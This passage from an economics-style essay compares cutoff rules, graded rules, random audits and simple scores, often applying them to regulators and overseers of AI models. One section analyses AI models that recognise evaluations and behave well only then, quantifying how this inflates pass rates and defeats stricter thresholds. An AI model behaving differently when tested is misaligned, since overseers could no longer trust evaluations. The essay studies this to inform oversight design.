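Which rule to use in practice depends on whether sampling noise or the width of the estimated range matters more. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) recommends putting the estimated range into Manski's formula if data are so abundant that sampling noise hardly matters. If data are scarce and the range is narrow, a planner can treat the effect as identified and use the plain cutoff. The paper's own method is for the cases in between, and it also covers asymmetric ranges.

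### Deciding whether to move a cutoff

Threshold rules often create partial identification themselves. If only people above a cutoff receive a treatment, comparing people just above and just below it shows the treatment's effect near the cutoff but not further away.

Yata applies his method to a programme in Burkina Faso that scored 293 villages and built schools in 132 of the highest-ranking. He asks whether to extend it to the top 20 per cent of the villages that missed out. He assumes that average enrolment, with or without a school, changes by no more than a fixed amount for each point of the score. For a plausible range of values of that amount, the minimax-regret rule is not to build.

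Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, study a Colombian education subsidy with one cutoff for ability and another for family wealth. They ask whether the government should raise the ability cutoff by 8, 32 or 38 points. At the existing boundary, the subsidy is worth about 6,300 dollars more per student than it costs, which is evidence against any increase. However, the further the cutoff moves, the less informative the boundary is about the students who would lose the subsidy. Qiu and Stoye try three limits on how fast the effect can change. Under all three, the worst-case optimal rule rejects the 8-point increase outright, but it makes the 38-point increase with probability 0, 11 or 24 per cent, depending on the limit. They call the three limits ad hoc, and they treat several estimated quantities as known.

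A regulator that blocks all AI models above a certain amount of computing power would face the same difficulty. It would have evidence about models near the cutoff and would have to make an assumption about how different larger models could be.

Such assumptions can make good data irrelevant. Montiel Olea and colleagues consider a government that wants to copy a policy from abroad and has estimates from two other countries. In one of their numerical examples, the first country is 7.5 units away on a measure of similarity, and its estimate has a standard error of 3.9. The second is 7.9 units away, with a standard error of 2.4. The effect can change by up to 2.5 per unit of distance. The optimal rules they derive use only the first country's estimate, even though the second country is almost as similar and its estimate is much more precise.

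Past data become useless when there is no limit on how much cases can differ. Opocher reports Stoye's result for cases whose features never recur exactly. If the old treatment is known to succeed 70 per cent of the time, a new one could change the success rate by anything from −70 to +30 percentage points. The minimax-regret rule then gives the new treatment to 30 per cent of patients, whatever earlier trials found. A regulator that considered every AI model incomparable with its predecessors would likewise be unable to use data from earlier models.

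### When large regrets count for more

Even when the effect is identified, the case for a cutoff depends on how the planner weighs large regrets against small ones. The usual criterion is average regret, so a 10 per cent chance of losing 10 is as bad as a certain loss of 1. In *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024) penalise large regrets more than proportionally, for example by squaring them.

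When regret is squared, a small hedge adds little to the penalty if a cutoff rule is right and removes much more if it is wrong. Suppose the effect of a treatment is either +10 or −10, and a cutoff rule treats everyone or no one. A planner who instead always does the opposite for 1 per cent of people has a regret of 0.1 when the cutoff is right and 9.9 when it is wrong. The squared regret rises from 0 to 0.01 in the first case and falls from 100 to 98.01 in the second. The hedge therefore lowers average squared regret if the cutoff is wrong more than about 0.5 per cent of the time. Kitagawa and colleagues prove that when the penalty is regret raised to any power greater than one, every plain cutoff is dominated by some other rule. Their proof covers a standard family of distributions and requires a limit on the size of the effect.

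For squared regret and bell-curve estimates, the minimax rule treats a share

1 / (1 + exp(−2.46t)),

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error. After 100 successes and 99 failures, each worth +1 or −1 compared with no treatment, the planner treats 54 per cent of people. If one success had been a failure, the share would be 46 per cent, whereas a cutoff at zero would switch from treating everyone to treating no one. Strong evidence brings the two rules together. At 0.84 standard errors above zero the share is 89 per cent, and at 1.64 it is 98.

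When the true effect is one standard error above zero, the cutoff rule has a 16 per cent chance of the largest possible regret, while the graded rule has only a 1.4 per cent chance of coming within 5 per cent of that maximum. But the graded rule has higher average regret, 0.21 compared with 0.16. A planner who makes thousands of small, unrelated decisions may care only about the average, and in that case should keep the cutoff.

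### Scores that don't point one way

A single cutoff can also fail without partial identification or special penalties, as it did when harmful behaviour had scores with twice the usual spread. Suppose an overseer counts the log entries that AI agents write. Very many entries may mean that an agent is stuck in a loop, and very few may mean that its logging has failed. Checking an agent incurs a loss of 1 but prevents a loss of 20 if something is wrong, so a check is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above 5 per cent.

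| Log entries | Agents | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Very few | 10 | 20% |
| Normal | 80 | 1% |
| Very many | 10 | 30% |

With two cutoffs, the overseer checks the first and last groups. The checks cost 20 and the faults they miss cost 16, for a total of 36. With the best single cutoff, the overseer checks only the agents with very many entries, and the total cost is 66. An overseer who reasons from the worst case, knowing only that the probability in the first group is at most 20 per cent, would still check both groups.

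A single cutoff works again if the overseer scores agents by the estimated probability of a fault.

A better score is harder to find when there are two kinds of danger. Suppose two monitors produce independent scores, x and y. For safe behaviour, each score follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One kind of harmful behaviour raises the average of x to 2, and the other raises the average of y to 2. All the rules in the table have a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

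| Raise the alarm if | First kind caught | Second kind caught |
|---|---|---|
| x is above 1.645 | 64% | 5% |
| x + y is above 2.33 | 41% | 41% |
| x or y is above 1.95 | 53% | 53% |

Adding the scores hides a strong warning from one monitor in the noise of the other, so two separate cutoffs are better. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a cutoff on e²ˣ + e²ʸ has the best worst case, slightly better than that of separate cutoffs. But this score is right only if harmful behaviour raises the average to 2. If it raises the average to 3, the best score is e³ˣ + e³ʸ, which ranks some cases differently. So an overseer who doesn't know how strong the signal will be has no single score that is best at every strength.

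### Staged access and decisions that cannot be divided

Partial release is practical for a hosted AI model. In the first example, the developer could give the new model to a random 60 per cent of accounts and leave the rest with the old one. A partial release can also produce evidence, a benefit these decision models leave out because they treat the decision as one-off. But if the first users are volunteers or trusted partners, they may differ from everyone else, and their experience again gives only a range for the effect on the public.

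The figure of 60 per cent assumes that harm and benefit are both proportional to the number of users. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that treating a share of the population requires that there be no spillovers between people. Misuse may violate this, because a few users can do much of the damage. If the harm from a dangerous model grew with the square root of the share of users given access, a full release would still risk a harm of 2, but the best share would fall to 52 per cent and the largest regret would rise to 1.44. If a single user could cause all the harm, any release would risk the full 2. The best choice would then be to release to everyone, because a partial release would sacrifice benefits without reducing the danger. If the possible harm were 4 instead, the best choice would be to release to no one. In this single-user case, the regulator again faces a yes-or-no decision that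 depends on whether the possible harm exceeds the possible benefit.

Publishing a model's weights is indivisible in a different way, since anyone can copy them. The regulator could still permit publication by lottery, with probability 0.6. Yata points out that the share and the probability lead to the same mathematical problem, because the criterion averages regret over the possible draws. After the draw, however, regret can be higher than that average. If the lottery forbids publication and the effect would have been +3, the regret is 3, whereas with a 60 per cent share it would be at most 1.2.

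A lottery also lacks the advantage that Kitagawa and colleagues found for treating a fraction of the population when the effect is identified. If the effect is 10, treating half the population gives a regret of 5 and a squared regret of 25. Tossing a coin to treat everyone or no one gives a squared regret of 0 or 100, which averages 50. In an all-or-nothing decision, the average penalty is proportional to the chance of a mistake, so Karlin and Rubin's theorem applies again and a cutoff is enough.

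Opocher doubts that policymakers would leave a decision for a whole population to chance, and Montiel Olea and colleagues mention the inconvenience of randomising and the unfairness of treating similar people differently. Banning lotteries wouldn't prevent randomising in effect, because a yes-or-no rule can depend on irrelevant details of the data, for example by releasing the model whenever the fifth decimal digit of the estimate is below 6. Montiel Olea and colleagues consider such rules unattractive and think it makes more sense to restrict the choice to reasonable rules, such as cutoffs. In the example with k = 2.5, insisting on a cutoff at zero raises the largest regret from 1.25 to 1.38 when the standard error is 1, and to 2.25 when it is 0.1.

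## Does a known cutoff invite gaming?

In the models of partial release, nobody tries to influence the estimate. But an applicant who knows that 50 points bring approval and 49 don't has a reason to look for one more point. Manipulating the score in this way is different from exploiting the details of a rule, as an agent does when it picks whichever edge of a gap suits it. A single known cutoff leaves few details to exploit, but everyone knows which number to change, and the whole reward for changing it comes from reaching the cutoff.

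Suppose an applicant gains 10 from passing a test and loses 2 for each point they dishonestly add to their score. Applicants with a true score of at least 50 are qualified, and there are 20 applicants per point of the scale. If the cutoff is 50, everyone up to 5 points below it cheats, so 100 unqualified applicants pass.

### Bunching at legal cutoffs

In this example, nobody reports a score between 45 and 50, and 100 extra applicants report exactly 50. Economists call such a pile-up *bunching* and have measured it at legal cutoffs.

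Spanish firms that report more than 6 million euros in revenue come under a special tax unit, which audits them more often and demands more information. The cutoff only triggers this closer scrutiny, but firms still avoid crossing it. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2013), in *Firms' Responses to Tax Enforcement Strategies*, examined the accounts of nearly all Spanish firms from 1999 to 2007 and found more firms just below the cutoff than expected. They calculate that the marginal firm reduces its reported revenue by up to 7.5 per cent, so a firm that would otherwise report almost 6.5 million euros reports just under 6 million.

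*Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) reports that the response was stronger in sectors where transactions leave more of a paper trail. That makes sense if firms fear an audit most where the auditor would find something. In an article for the University of Warwick, one of the two economists recommends replacing the cutoff, which had not changed since 1995, with enforcement that increases with a firm's size and complexity.

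Firms can also change what they do instead of what they report. Many French labour laws start to apply at 50 employees, and a firm that stops hiring at 49 to avoid them really is smaller. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimate that these laws cost firms the same as a 2.3 per cent variable tax on labour.

A cutoff on computing power could also cause bunching, for instance if developers split or relabel training runs, but the bunching would be much harder to detect. The Spanish study covered almost every firm in the country, whereas a regulator with a few dozen AI models near a cutoff could hardly tell bunching from chance.

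### Three replies

The overseer in the example can respond in three ways.

- *Raise the cutoff to 55.* Unqualified applicants would have to spend more than 10 to reach it, so they give up. But qualified applicants with true scores between 50 and 55 now have to inflate their scores as well.
- *Let the chance of approval rise gradually*, from 0 at a score of 47.5 to 100 per cent at 52.5. Each extra point is then worth 2, which is what it costs, so nobody gains by cheating.
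- *Audit at random.* The overseer keeps the cutoff at 50, checks 10 per cent of those who pass, and makes sure that a cheater who is caught ends up 100 worse off than one who isn't. The expected loss of 10 cancels the gain from passing.

| Rule | Wrong decisions | Spent on raising scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 50 | 100 | 500, by unqualified applicants |
| Cutoff at 55 | 0 | 500, by qualified applicants |
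| Gradual, from 47.5 to 52.5 | 25 | 0 |
| Cutoff at 50 with audits | 0 | 0, but the audits cost money |

### Raising the cutoff

A theorem supports the first reply. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models an institution that publishes a yes-or-no rule and applicants who know the rule and change their features at a cost. The institution wants its decisions to match the original features. Costs are *separable* if the cost of reaching a point is a score for that point minus an amount that depends only on where the applicant started. In that case, the best rule is a single cutoff, however many features there are. An applicant who cheats moves to the accepted point with the lowest score. The institution can therefore accept every point with a higher score too without changing who gets in, and the result is a cutoff on the score.

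The score then weights each test by how hard it is to fake. Suppose a developer needs 2 units of effort to fake a point on test A and 1 unit to fake a point on test B. The best rule is a cutoff on 2A + B, even if B is the better guide to safety. This rests on the strong assumption that a developer who lets A fall by one point can use the saved effort to raise B by two.

If applicants have several ways to cheat, each with its own separable cost, the institution may need a separate cutoff for each, approving only those who clear them all. Hardt and colleagues show that, for arbitrary costs, even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can find even a locally optimal rule.

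Raising the cutoff also works only if cheating costs every applicant the same. Suppose it costs half of the applicants 1 per point and the other half 2. With a cutoff of 55, applicants in the first half can cheat from as low as 45, so 50 unqualified applicants pass. With a cutoff of 60, the first half are sorted correctly, but 50 qualified applicants in the second half give up. Every cutoff between 55 and 60 also results in 50 mistakes.

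Hardt and colleagues point out that keeping the cutoff secret isn't a robust alternative, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. They add that the public may have good reasons to want the rule published, and that the law sometimes requires publication.

### A gradual chance of approval

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, allow the institution to randomise. They define a rule's *efficiency* as its accuracy minus the costs qualified applicants incur to change their scores. For a single score and fairly general costs, they prove that at least one rule with the highest possible efficiency gives nobody a reason to cheat.

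The proof takes any rule and builds a new one that gives each applicant the same net gain as cheating would have, without the cheating. With the cutoff at 55, an applicant at 52 would spend 6 to gain 10, a net gain of 4. The new rule approves that applicant with probability 0.4, which is also worth 4 and requires no spending. Doing this for everyone replaces the cutoff with an approval probability that rises steadily from 0 at 50 to 1 at 55, with the same efficiency as before. Shifting this slope down so that its middle is at 50 then halves the loss.

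This measure of efficiency treats a wrong decision as no worse than an applicant's loss of 10. The gradual rule's 25 wrong decisions then add up to a loss of 250, compared with 500 for the raised cutoff. If each wrong decision counted as a loss of more than 20, the raised cutoff would be better. That is more likely for a dangerous AI model, because a wrong approval could do far more harm than some extra trouble for honest developers. Braverman and Garg note that their theorem no longer holds when applicants' spending counts for less than accuracy.

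A gradual rule is also hard to stick to. Once nobody cheats, the overseer would make fewer mistakes by switching to a sharp cutoff at 50. But applicants who expect the switch will start cheating again. Braverman and Garg prove that every randomised rule that is more accurate than the best deterministic one has this problem. The law may also forbid treating identical applicants differently.

They suggest making the score noisier instead. If the test in the example adds a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the overseer can use a plain cutoff at 50. One more point then raises the chance of passing by at most 20 percentage points, so cheating isn't worthwhile. The overseer makes about 32 mistakes instead of 25 but has no reason to abandon the cutoff. Noise can also make a rule fairer. In one of their examples, the most accurate single cutoff is less accurate for a minority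 whose costs are higher or lower than the majority's, and a suitable amount of noise removes this difference in accuracy.

Both remedies fail if applicants can try again. Under the gradual rule, an applicant with a true score of 48.5 has a 20 per cent chance of passing a single attempt, but a 67 per cent chance of passing at least one of five independent attempts. This matters for automated tests of AI models, which are easy to repeat.

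### When the scale is too short

An overseer can raise the cutoff only if the scale has room above it. Suppose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 53, and lowering a score costs almost nothing. If cheating costs 2 per point, an applicant at 50 can reach the top of the scale for 6, and many unqualified applicants can reach it for less than 10. With a plain cutoff at 53, everyone above 48 passes.

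*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) derives the best test for such cases. In its model, the regulator gains from an approval in proportion to how far the true score exceeds the standard, and loses in proportion to how far it falls short. The table applies the paper's theorem to the example, where passing is still worth 10.

| Cost of cheating per point | Score with the best chance | Approval of qualified applicants | Unqualified applicants with some chance |
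|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.5 and above | 100% | none |
| 2 | 53 | 100% | those above 48 |
| 1 | 53 | 60% | those above 47 |
| 0 | none | 0% | none |

When cheating costs 4 per point, a raised cutoff sorts everyone correctly. When it costs 2 per point, the test approves every applicant who scores 53, and the chance of approval falls by 20 percentage points for each point below that. An applicant at 49 has a 20 per cent chance without cheating and would gain nothing by paying 8 for certain approval. Qualified applicants inflate their scores to 53. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" because it separates qualified applicants from unqualified ones, and they show that the best test requires it.

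When cheating costs 1 per point, the regulator approves even the top score only 60 per cent of the time, because a better chance would attract applicants with very low true scores. If cheating is free, the test provides no information, so the regulator has to treat everyone alike. Here it rejects them all because the average applicant is unqualified.

### Relying less on the score

Some decisions come in degrees, such as how much access to grant a developer or how large a loan to offer. For these, Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that a decision-maker should commit to using the score less than the data seem to justify. In their model the decision is a weight β times the score, plus a constant, and

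score = true quality + β × m × gaming ability,

where m measures how easily people can manipulate the score. A larger weight makes people manipulate more. If everyone had the same gaming ability, the decision-maker could simply subtract its effect, but people differ, so more manipulation makes the score less informative.

In their numerical example, m is 1, and quality and gaming ability vary equally and independently. A naive decision-maker sees that the score matches quality perfectly before anyone manipulates it, and uses a weight of 1. The mean squared error is then 1.00, the same as ignoring the score and treating everyone as average. If the decision-maker keeps re-estimating the weight as people react, the weight settles at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.29. As with the gradual rule, the decision-maker is tempted to deviate, because once the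 weight is 0.59, the new data would justify 0.74. A decision-maker who gives in ends up back at 0.68.

Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules, so their theorem does not cover yes-or-no decisions. The theorem does give another reason for the Spanish proposal to let enforcement rise with size. When a decision can vary by degree, a flatter rule reduces the reward for each manipulated point.

### Audits

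Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, design the score and the audits together. An audit finds a fake with probability p, and a cheater who is caught ends up worse off by L than one who isn't. Faking a feature stops paying when

p × L ≥ the gain from faking it.

In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example, approval is worth 1, and an applicant can earn a credential honestly for 0.6 or fake a statement of assets for 0.2. A cheater who is caught loses 2. With 5 per cent detection, faking costs 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. With 40 per cent detection, it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. A 20 per cent detection rate would be enough to deter faking. Because audits sometimes accuse honest people, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that welfare is highest when audits only just deter cheating.

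Weaker audits still deter some applicants. If a cheater's average loss from the audits in the first example is 4 instead of 10, applicants between 3 and 5 points below the cutoff stop cheating and those closer to it continue. The penalty matters as much as the audit rate. If a cheater who is caught loses only the approval, L is 10 and the overseer has to detect every fake to deter those just below the cutoff. The overseer needs a detection rate of 50 per cent to deter a developer that earns 5 billion from a release and, if caught, loses those earnings and pays a fine of at most 5 billion.

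Applicants respond only to the product of p and L, so severe penalties with rare audits can deter them as much as mild penalties with frequent audits. But Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties with little detection, while a social planner prefers the reverse.

#### Auditing below a cutoff or at random

Audits can themselves follow a cutoff. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers a borrower who alone knows how much a project has earned, and a lender who can find out only through a costly audit. Unaudited borrowers must all pay the same fixed sum, because if the payment depended on their reports, they would report whatever made it smallest. Townsend proves, under some conditions on preferences and costs, that under the best non-random contract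 the lender audits whenever earnings fall below a cutoff and never when they are above it. This resembles ordinary debt, where the borrower either pays in full or goes through bankruptcy.

But Townsend then shows that random audits can do better. Suppose a project earns either 100 or 20, the borrower owes 60 in the first case and 10 in the second, and a borrower caught lying in an audit loses everything. A borrower who earned 100 keeps 40 by reporting honestly. A borrower who earned 100 but claims 20 keeps 90 if there is no audit and nothing if there is one. If the borrower cares only about the average, an audit rate of 56 per cent is enough to make lying unprofitable, so auditing every low report wastes almost half of the audits. Deterring a borrower who dreads losing everything takes even fewer audits.

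Economists have since extended this result to taxation. Under very general conditions, the best scheme audits some reports at random and rewards taxpayers whose reports turn out to be true. In a related model where both sides care only about average payments, the audit probability falls as reported wealth rises, instead of dropping from certainty to zero at a single cutoff.

It is harder to check whether an auditor is following a random policy than a cutoff. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) explains that monitoring compliance with a random policy is extremely difficult. The auditor also has a reason to deviate, because once the threat of audits has made everyone honest, each audit costs money and finds nothing. With a cutoff, anyone who sees a low report and no audit knows that the auditor has broken the rule. According to *Disputes, debt, and equity* (2019), random checks may be best when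 audits are imperfect and expensive, but "things are very different" when audits are cheap enough.

### AI models that recognise a test

For AI, both the developer and the model can distort a score. A developer can tune a model to a known test, much as a teacher can teach to an exam. Language models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

Perez-Richet and Skreta's main example is close to the second case. Some car manufacturers installed software that kept emissions low during official tests and controlled them less effectively on the road. An AI model that behaves well only when it recognises a test does the same, and doing so may take almost no effort. If so, the bottom row of the table applies, and neither a higher cutoff nor a gradual rule helps.

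An unsafe model can pass a test much more often even if it recognises only some of the tasks as tests. Suppose the model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the tasks that it takes for real work, and passes if it completes 100 tasks without misbehaving. If it never recognises the test, it passes 0.6 per cent of the time. If it has a 0.8 probability of recognising each task as a test, and behaves well whenever it does, it passes 37 per cent of the time. The pass mark already allows no misbehaviour, so the overseer can't make it stricter and would need about 510 tasks to bring the pass rate back to 0.6 per cent. If the model recognises every task as a test, it always passes, however many tasks there are.

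A known cutoff can also push scores down. If a high score on a test of dangerous abilities triggers extra safeguards, the developer or the model may prefer a low one, just as Spanish firms prefer to report less revenue. An overseer who relies on such a trigger needs evidence that the model was trying to score well.

When falsification is free, Perez-Richet and Skreta find that a test can be informative only if the overseer can detect the falsification and discount the result. In the example, an overseer who knew which 80 of the 100 tasks the model had recognised would treat the result as a test of only 20 tasks. But a model may recognise a test and still behave just as well in real use, in which case the discount discards good evidence. To find out, the overseer has to compare the model's behaviour on tasks it recognises as tests with its behaviour on tasks it doesn't.

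Random checks on ordinary use avoid part of this problem, because the model can't prepare for a test that looks exactly like its work. But they find the danger only after release, and their deterrent effect is uncertain. A fine can deter a developer that knows its model is unsafe, but not one that trusts a misleading score. It is also unclear what would deter the model, since the threat of retraining or withdrawal works only if the model takes it into account.

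## What do simple rules gain in auditability, and what do they lose in accuracy?

Outsiders can monitor a fixed cutoff more easily than random checks. Suppose an overseer promises to review every action whose estimated risk is above 0.005, and to send no more than 5 per cent of harmless actions to review. An auditor then has to check three things:

- that the overseer measured the score correctly;
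- that the overseer applied the cutoff;
- that the error rates are as promised.

The auditor checks compliance with the cutoff by comparing the logged scores with the logged decisions. One unreviewed action with a score of 0.006 proves a violation. If a random sample of 299 records contains no mistakes, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the overseer misapplied the cutoff in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The auditor could not make this comparison if reviewers decided each case on its merits.

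The score can be much harder to check than the rule, and a one-line rule may depend on a score that nobody understands. Documents can confirm a person's age or the size of a deposit. If the score comes from a large neural network, the auditor can rerun the network and get the same number, but that doesn't show that the number measures risk.

### How many cases an auditor needs

The error rates are a matter of statistics. Hoeffding's inequality states that in n independent cases, the observed rate differs from the true rate by ε or more with a probability of at most

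2 exp(−2nε²).

The auditor needs about 4,600 harmless cases to keep the error to at most 2 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence (ε = 0.02, with a 0.05 probability of a larger error).

Suppose the overseer uses a different cutoff for each of ten groups and promises a false-alarm rate for each. To be 95 per cent confident that all ten estimates are right, the auditor can allow each only a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong. That requires about 7,500 cases per group, or 75,000 in total.

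The number of cases needed for an audit grows with the number of false-alarm rates the overseer promises, not with the complexity of the rule. Confirming a neural network's overall false-alarm rate takes 4,600 cases, the same as for a single cutoff, but a single cutoff would need 75,000 if the overseer promised a rate for each of ten groups. A cutoff does have an advantage if the overseer may want to move it later, because the same 4,600 cases confirm the false-alarm rate at every possible cutoff on that score. This follows from a result of Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, later sharpened by Massart. If the overseer could instead switch between 1,000 unrelated rules, confirming their rates with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 13,000 cases.

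These numbers hold whatever the true rate is. An auditor who already knows that the rate is close to 5 per cent can use the usual normal approximation, and then needs only about 460 cases for one cutoff and 9,400 for ten.

Missed detections are harder to audit because the auditor needs harmful cases. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, collecting 4,600 harmful cases requires about 4.6 million actions, and someone has to identify the harmful ones.

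### Rules that outsiders can enforce

Kang derived ceilings from a regulator's ignorance of who causes harm. In *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) also argue for ceilings, but because violations are easier to detect. One of their examples is a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, which anyone who walks past an open shop can help enforce by reporting it. If the government taxed Sunday sales instead, shops could record them as Saturday sales, and an inspector would have to check the books.

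In the model, an enforcer gets a reward A for each conviction. Proving a violation costs c, and finding an unpaid tax costs a further K. The enforcer therefore enforces a ban if A > c, but a tax only if A > K + c. Suppose 100 firms engage in an activity that does harm of 12 per firm. The activity is worth 20 each to 30 of the firms and 5 each to the other 70.

| Policy | Who operates | Total benefit minus harm |
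|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | All 100 firms | −250 |
| Ban | Nobody | 0 |
| Tax of 12, enforced | The 30 firms that gain most | 240 |

If A is 10, c is 4 and K is 8, nobody enforces the tax. The ban is then the best available policy, although it stops 30 firms that should operate. The government could offer a larger reward, but that would also encourage enforcers to bring false cases.

The argument depends on whether outsiders can see violations. Neighbours notice an illegal building, but they wouldn't notice a training run that exceeded a limit on computing power, so enforcing that limit still requires an inspector with access to the data centre.

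*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of two kinds of law. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with "drive no faster than 90 kilometres an hour", whereas courts or officials decide what a standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" requires afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create but less to interpret and apply. Suppose a rule costs 500,000 to write and 100 each time it is applied, and a standard costs 50,000 and 1,000. The rule is cheaper overall once there are more than 500 cases, which an automated monitor could reach in minutes. People are also more likely to follow a rule, if they can easily find out what it requires, than a standard whose content they learn only after acting.

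Kaplow treats the choice between simple and complex laws as separate from the choice between rules and standards. A tax code, for example, is a set of rules, but it isn't simple. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) points out that algorithms can be far more complex than traditional legal rules and so can deal with more specific situations. An overseer can therefore commit to a complex rule in advance, so the advantages of rules over standards are not in themselves a reason to prefer a single cutoff.

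### How much a threshold can lose

*Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) compares thresholds with the best possible list of permitted actions. The principal knows the agent's bias towards each action, but only the agent sees what each action is worth to the principal. The agent picks the permitted action with the highest sum of value to the principal and bias. A threshold permits every action whose bias is at or below a fixed level. A firm's price cap on new equipment is such a threshold, because staff who don't pay for the equipment are biased towards more expensive machines.

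For example, suppose an operator decides which of three tools an agent may use.

| Tool | Agent's bias | Value to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 or 0, equally likely |
| B | 8 | 3 |
| C | 9 | 12 or 0, equally likely |

The best list is A and C, which is worth 8.5 to the operator on average. A threshold can't include C without B. Permitting only A is worth 5, permitting A and B is worth 3, and permitting all three is worth 7.5. The best threshold therefore permits all three, and is worth 12 per cent less than the best list.

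Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that if the values are independent, the best threshold is worth at least a third of the best list. Let u be the highest bias on the best list. The agent can always get at least u, so any action it picks with bias b is worth at least u − b to the operator. The proof divides the operator's payoff into this minimum and the surplus above it, which in the example average 2.25 and 6.25. A threshold at u gives the operator at least the average surplus, and a somewhat lower threshold gives at least half the average minimum. The best list is therefore worth at most the first threshold's payoff plus twice the second's, which is at most three times the better of the two.

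The bound is tight. In an example with five actions, the best list leaves out two actions that attract the agent but are worth little, and it earns almost three times as much as any threshold. But finding the best list is NP-hard, whereas the principal can find the best threshold by trying them all. With 50 actions, there are at most 50 thresholds to compare and about 10¹⁵ lists.

The threshold is also less sensitive to mistakes about the agent. If the agent's bias towards C is really 10.5, it prefers C to A even when C is worthless. The list of A and C is then worth only 6, while the threshold that permits all three tools is still worth 7.5.

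The guarantee breaks down if the agent has an outside option that the principal can't forbid and whose value is uncertain. The loss can then grow in proportion to the number of actions. In Khodabakhsh and colleagues' example, a threshold would earn about a thirtieth of the best payoff with 100 useful actions, but one of those actions would have to be worth about 10¹⁹⁸ times what the best list earns on average. They prove that the loss factor grows no faster than log ρ / log log ρ, where ρ is the highest possible value divided by the best average payoff, so thresholds do badly only when the best list depends on huge and extremely rare payoffs.

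Correlated values are a more realistic problem, since an AI agent's tools might well have them, for instance if several tools depend on the same service and fail together. When values are correlated, the loss factor can grow with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability of the least likely combination of values.

A guarantee of one third is weak even where it holds, and the model assumes that no action is worth less than zero. A bound on the share of the benefits does not protect an operator who fears that some action could do great harm.

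### Simple scores and complex ones

Losses are often much smaller in data from real decisions. In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) studied 165,000 cases in which American judges decided whether to release defendants before trial or set bail. They scored each defendant on only two facts, age and the number of earlier court dates missed. A 22-year-old gets 6 points for age and a 55-year-old gets none. One missed date adds 6 points, and four or more add 10. The rule is to release everyone who scores below 10.5.

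Jung and colleagues compared this score with a 64-feature random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. At any given release rate, the two led to almost the same share of missed court dates, and both did better than nearly every judge. The judges had released 69 per cent of defendants, and 13.3 per cent of all defendants missed a court date. Jung and colleagues estimate that judges using the simple rule could release 84 per cent, while the share of all defendants who missed a court date would rise only to 13.6 per cent.

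Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so these figures rely on a statistical model. The judges may have known something that isn't in the data. Jung and colleagues checked how much this could matter by assuming a hidden trait that doubles a defendant's odds of release and can double or halve the odds of missing a court date. Their estimates typically changed by about half a percentage point. The judges' decisions are also easy to improve on. Some judges released half of their defendants and others more than 90 per cent, so part of the improvement comes from consistency alone.

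Building such a score means selecting a few features, fitting a regression to them, and rounding the weights to small whole numbers. On 22 public datasets, scores with at most five features did about as well as regressions that used all the features (38 on average). The measure was the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It averaged 87 per cent for the simple scores and 92 per cent for random forests.

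Jung and colleagues explain this small gap with a theorem. Suppose the full scores of positive and negative cases follow bell curves with the same spread, and simplifying a score adds bell-curve noise with γ times the variance within each class. Then

AUC of the simple score = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full score) / √(1 + γ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. With γ = 0.5, an AUC of 92 per cent falls to 87. Much of the noise does no damage because it moves cases that are far from the cutoff and stay on the same side of it.

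A five-point gap in AUC can matter more to an overseer who can tolerate very few false alarms. Under the theorem's assumptions, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a score with an AUC of 92 per cent catches 37 per cent of harmful cases, and one with an AUC of 87 per cent catches 23 per cent. The theorem also treats the errors as random noise, but they do not average out if the simplified score always underrates the same kind of case.

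### Which banks would fail

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 let economists compare simple and complex scores when mistakes were very costly. The simple score, the *leverage ratio*, is a bank's capital divided by its total assets. The more complex *risk-weighted capital ratio* gives safer assets less weight in that total, so a bank needs less capital to hold them. Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England presented early results in 2012. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 116 large banks, 42 of which failed, in 25 countries.

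The best cutoff for each measure was the one with the largest difference between the hit rate (the share of failing banks it flagged) and the false-alarm rate (the share of surviving banks it flagged). A leverage ratio below 4.15 per cent flagged 74 per cent of the banks that failed and 35 per cent of those that survived, a difference of 39 points. The best cutoff for the risk-weighted ratio gave a difference of only about 22 points. Simple measures of how banks funded themselves also did better than complex ones.

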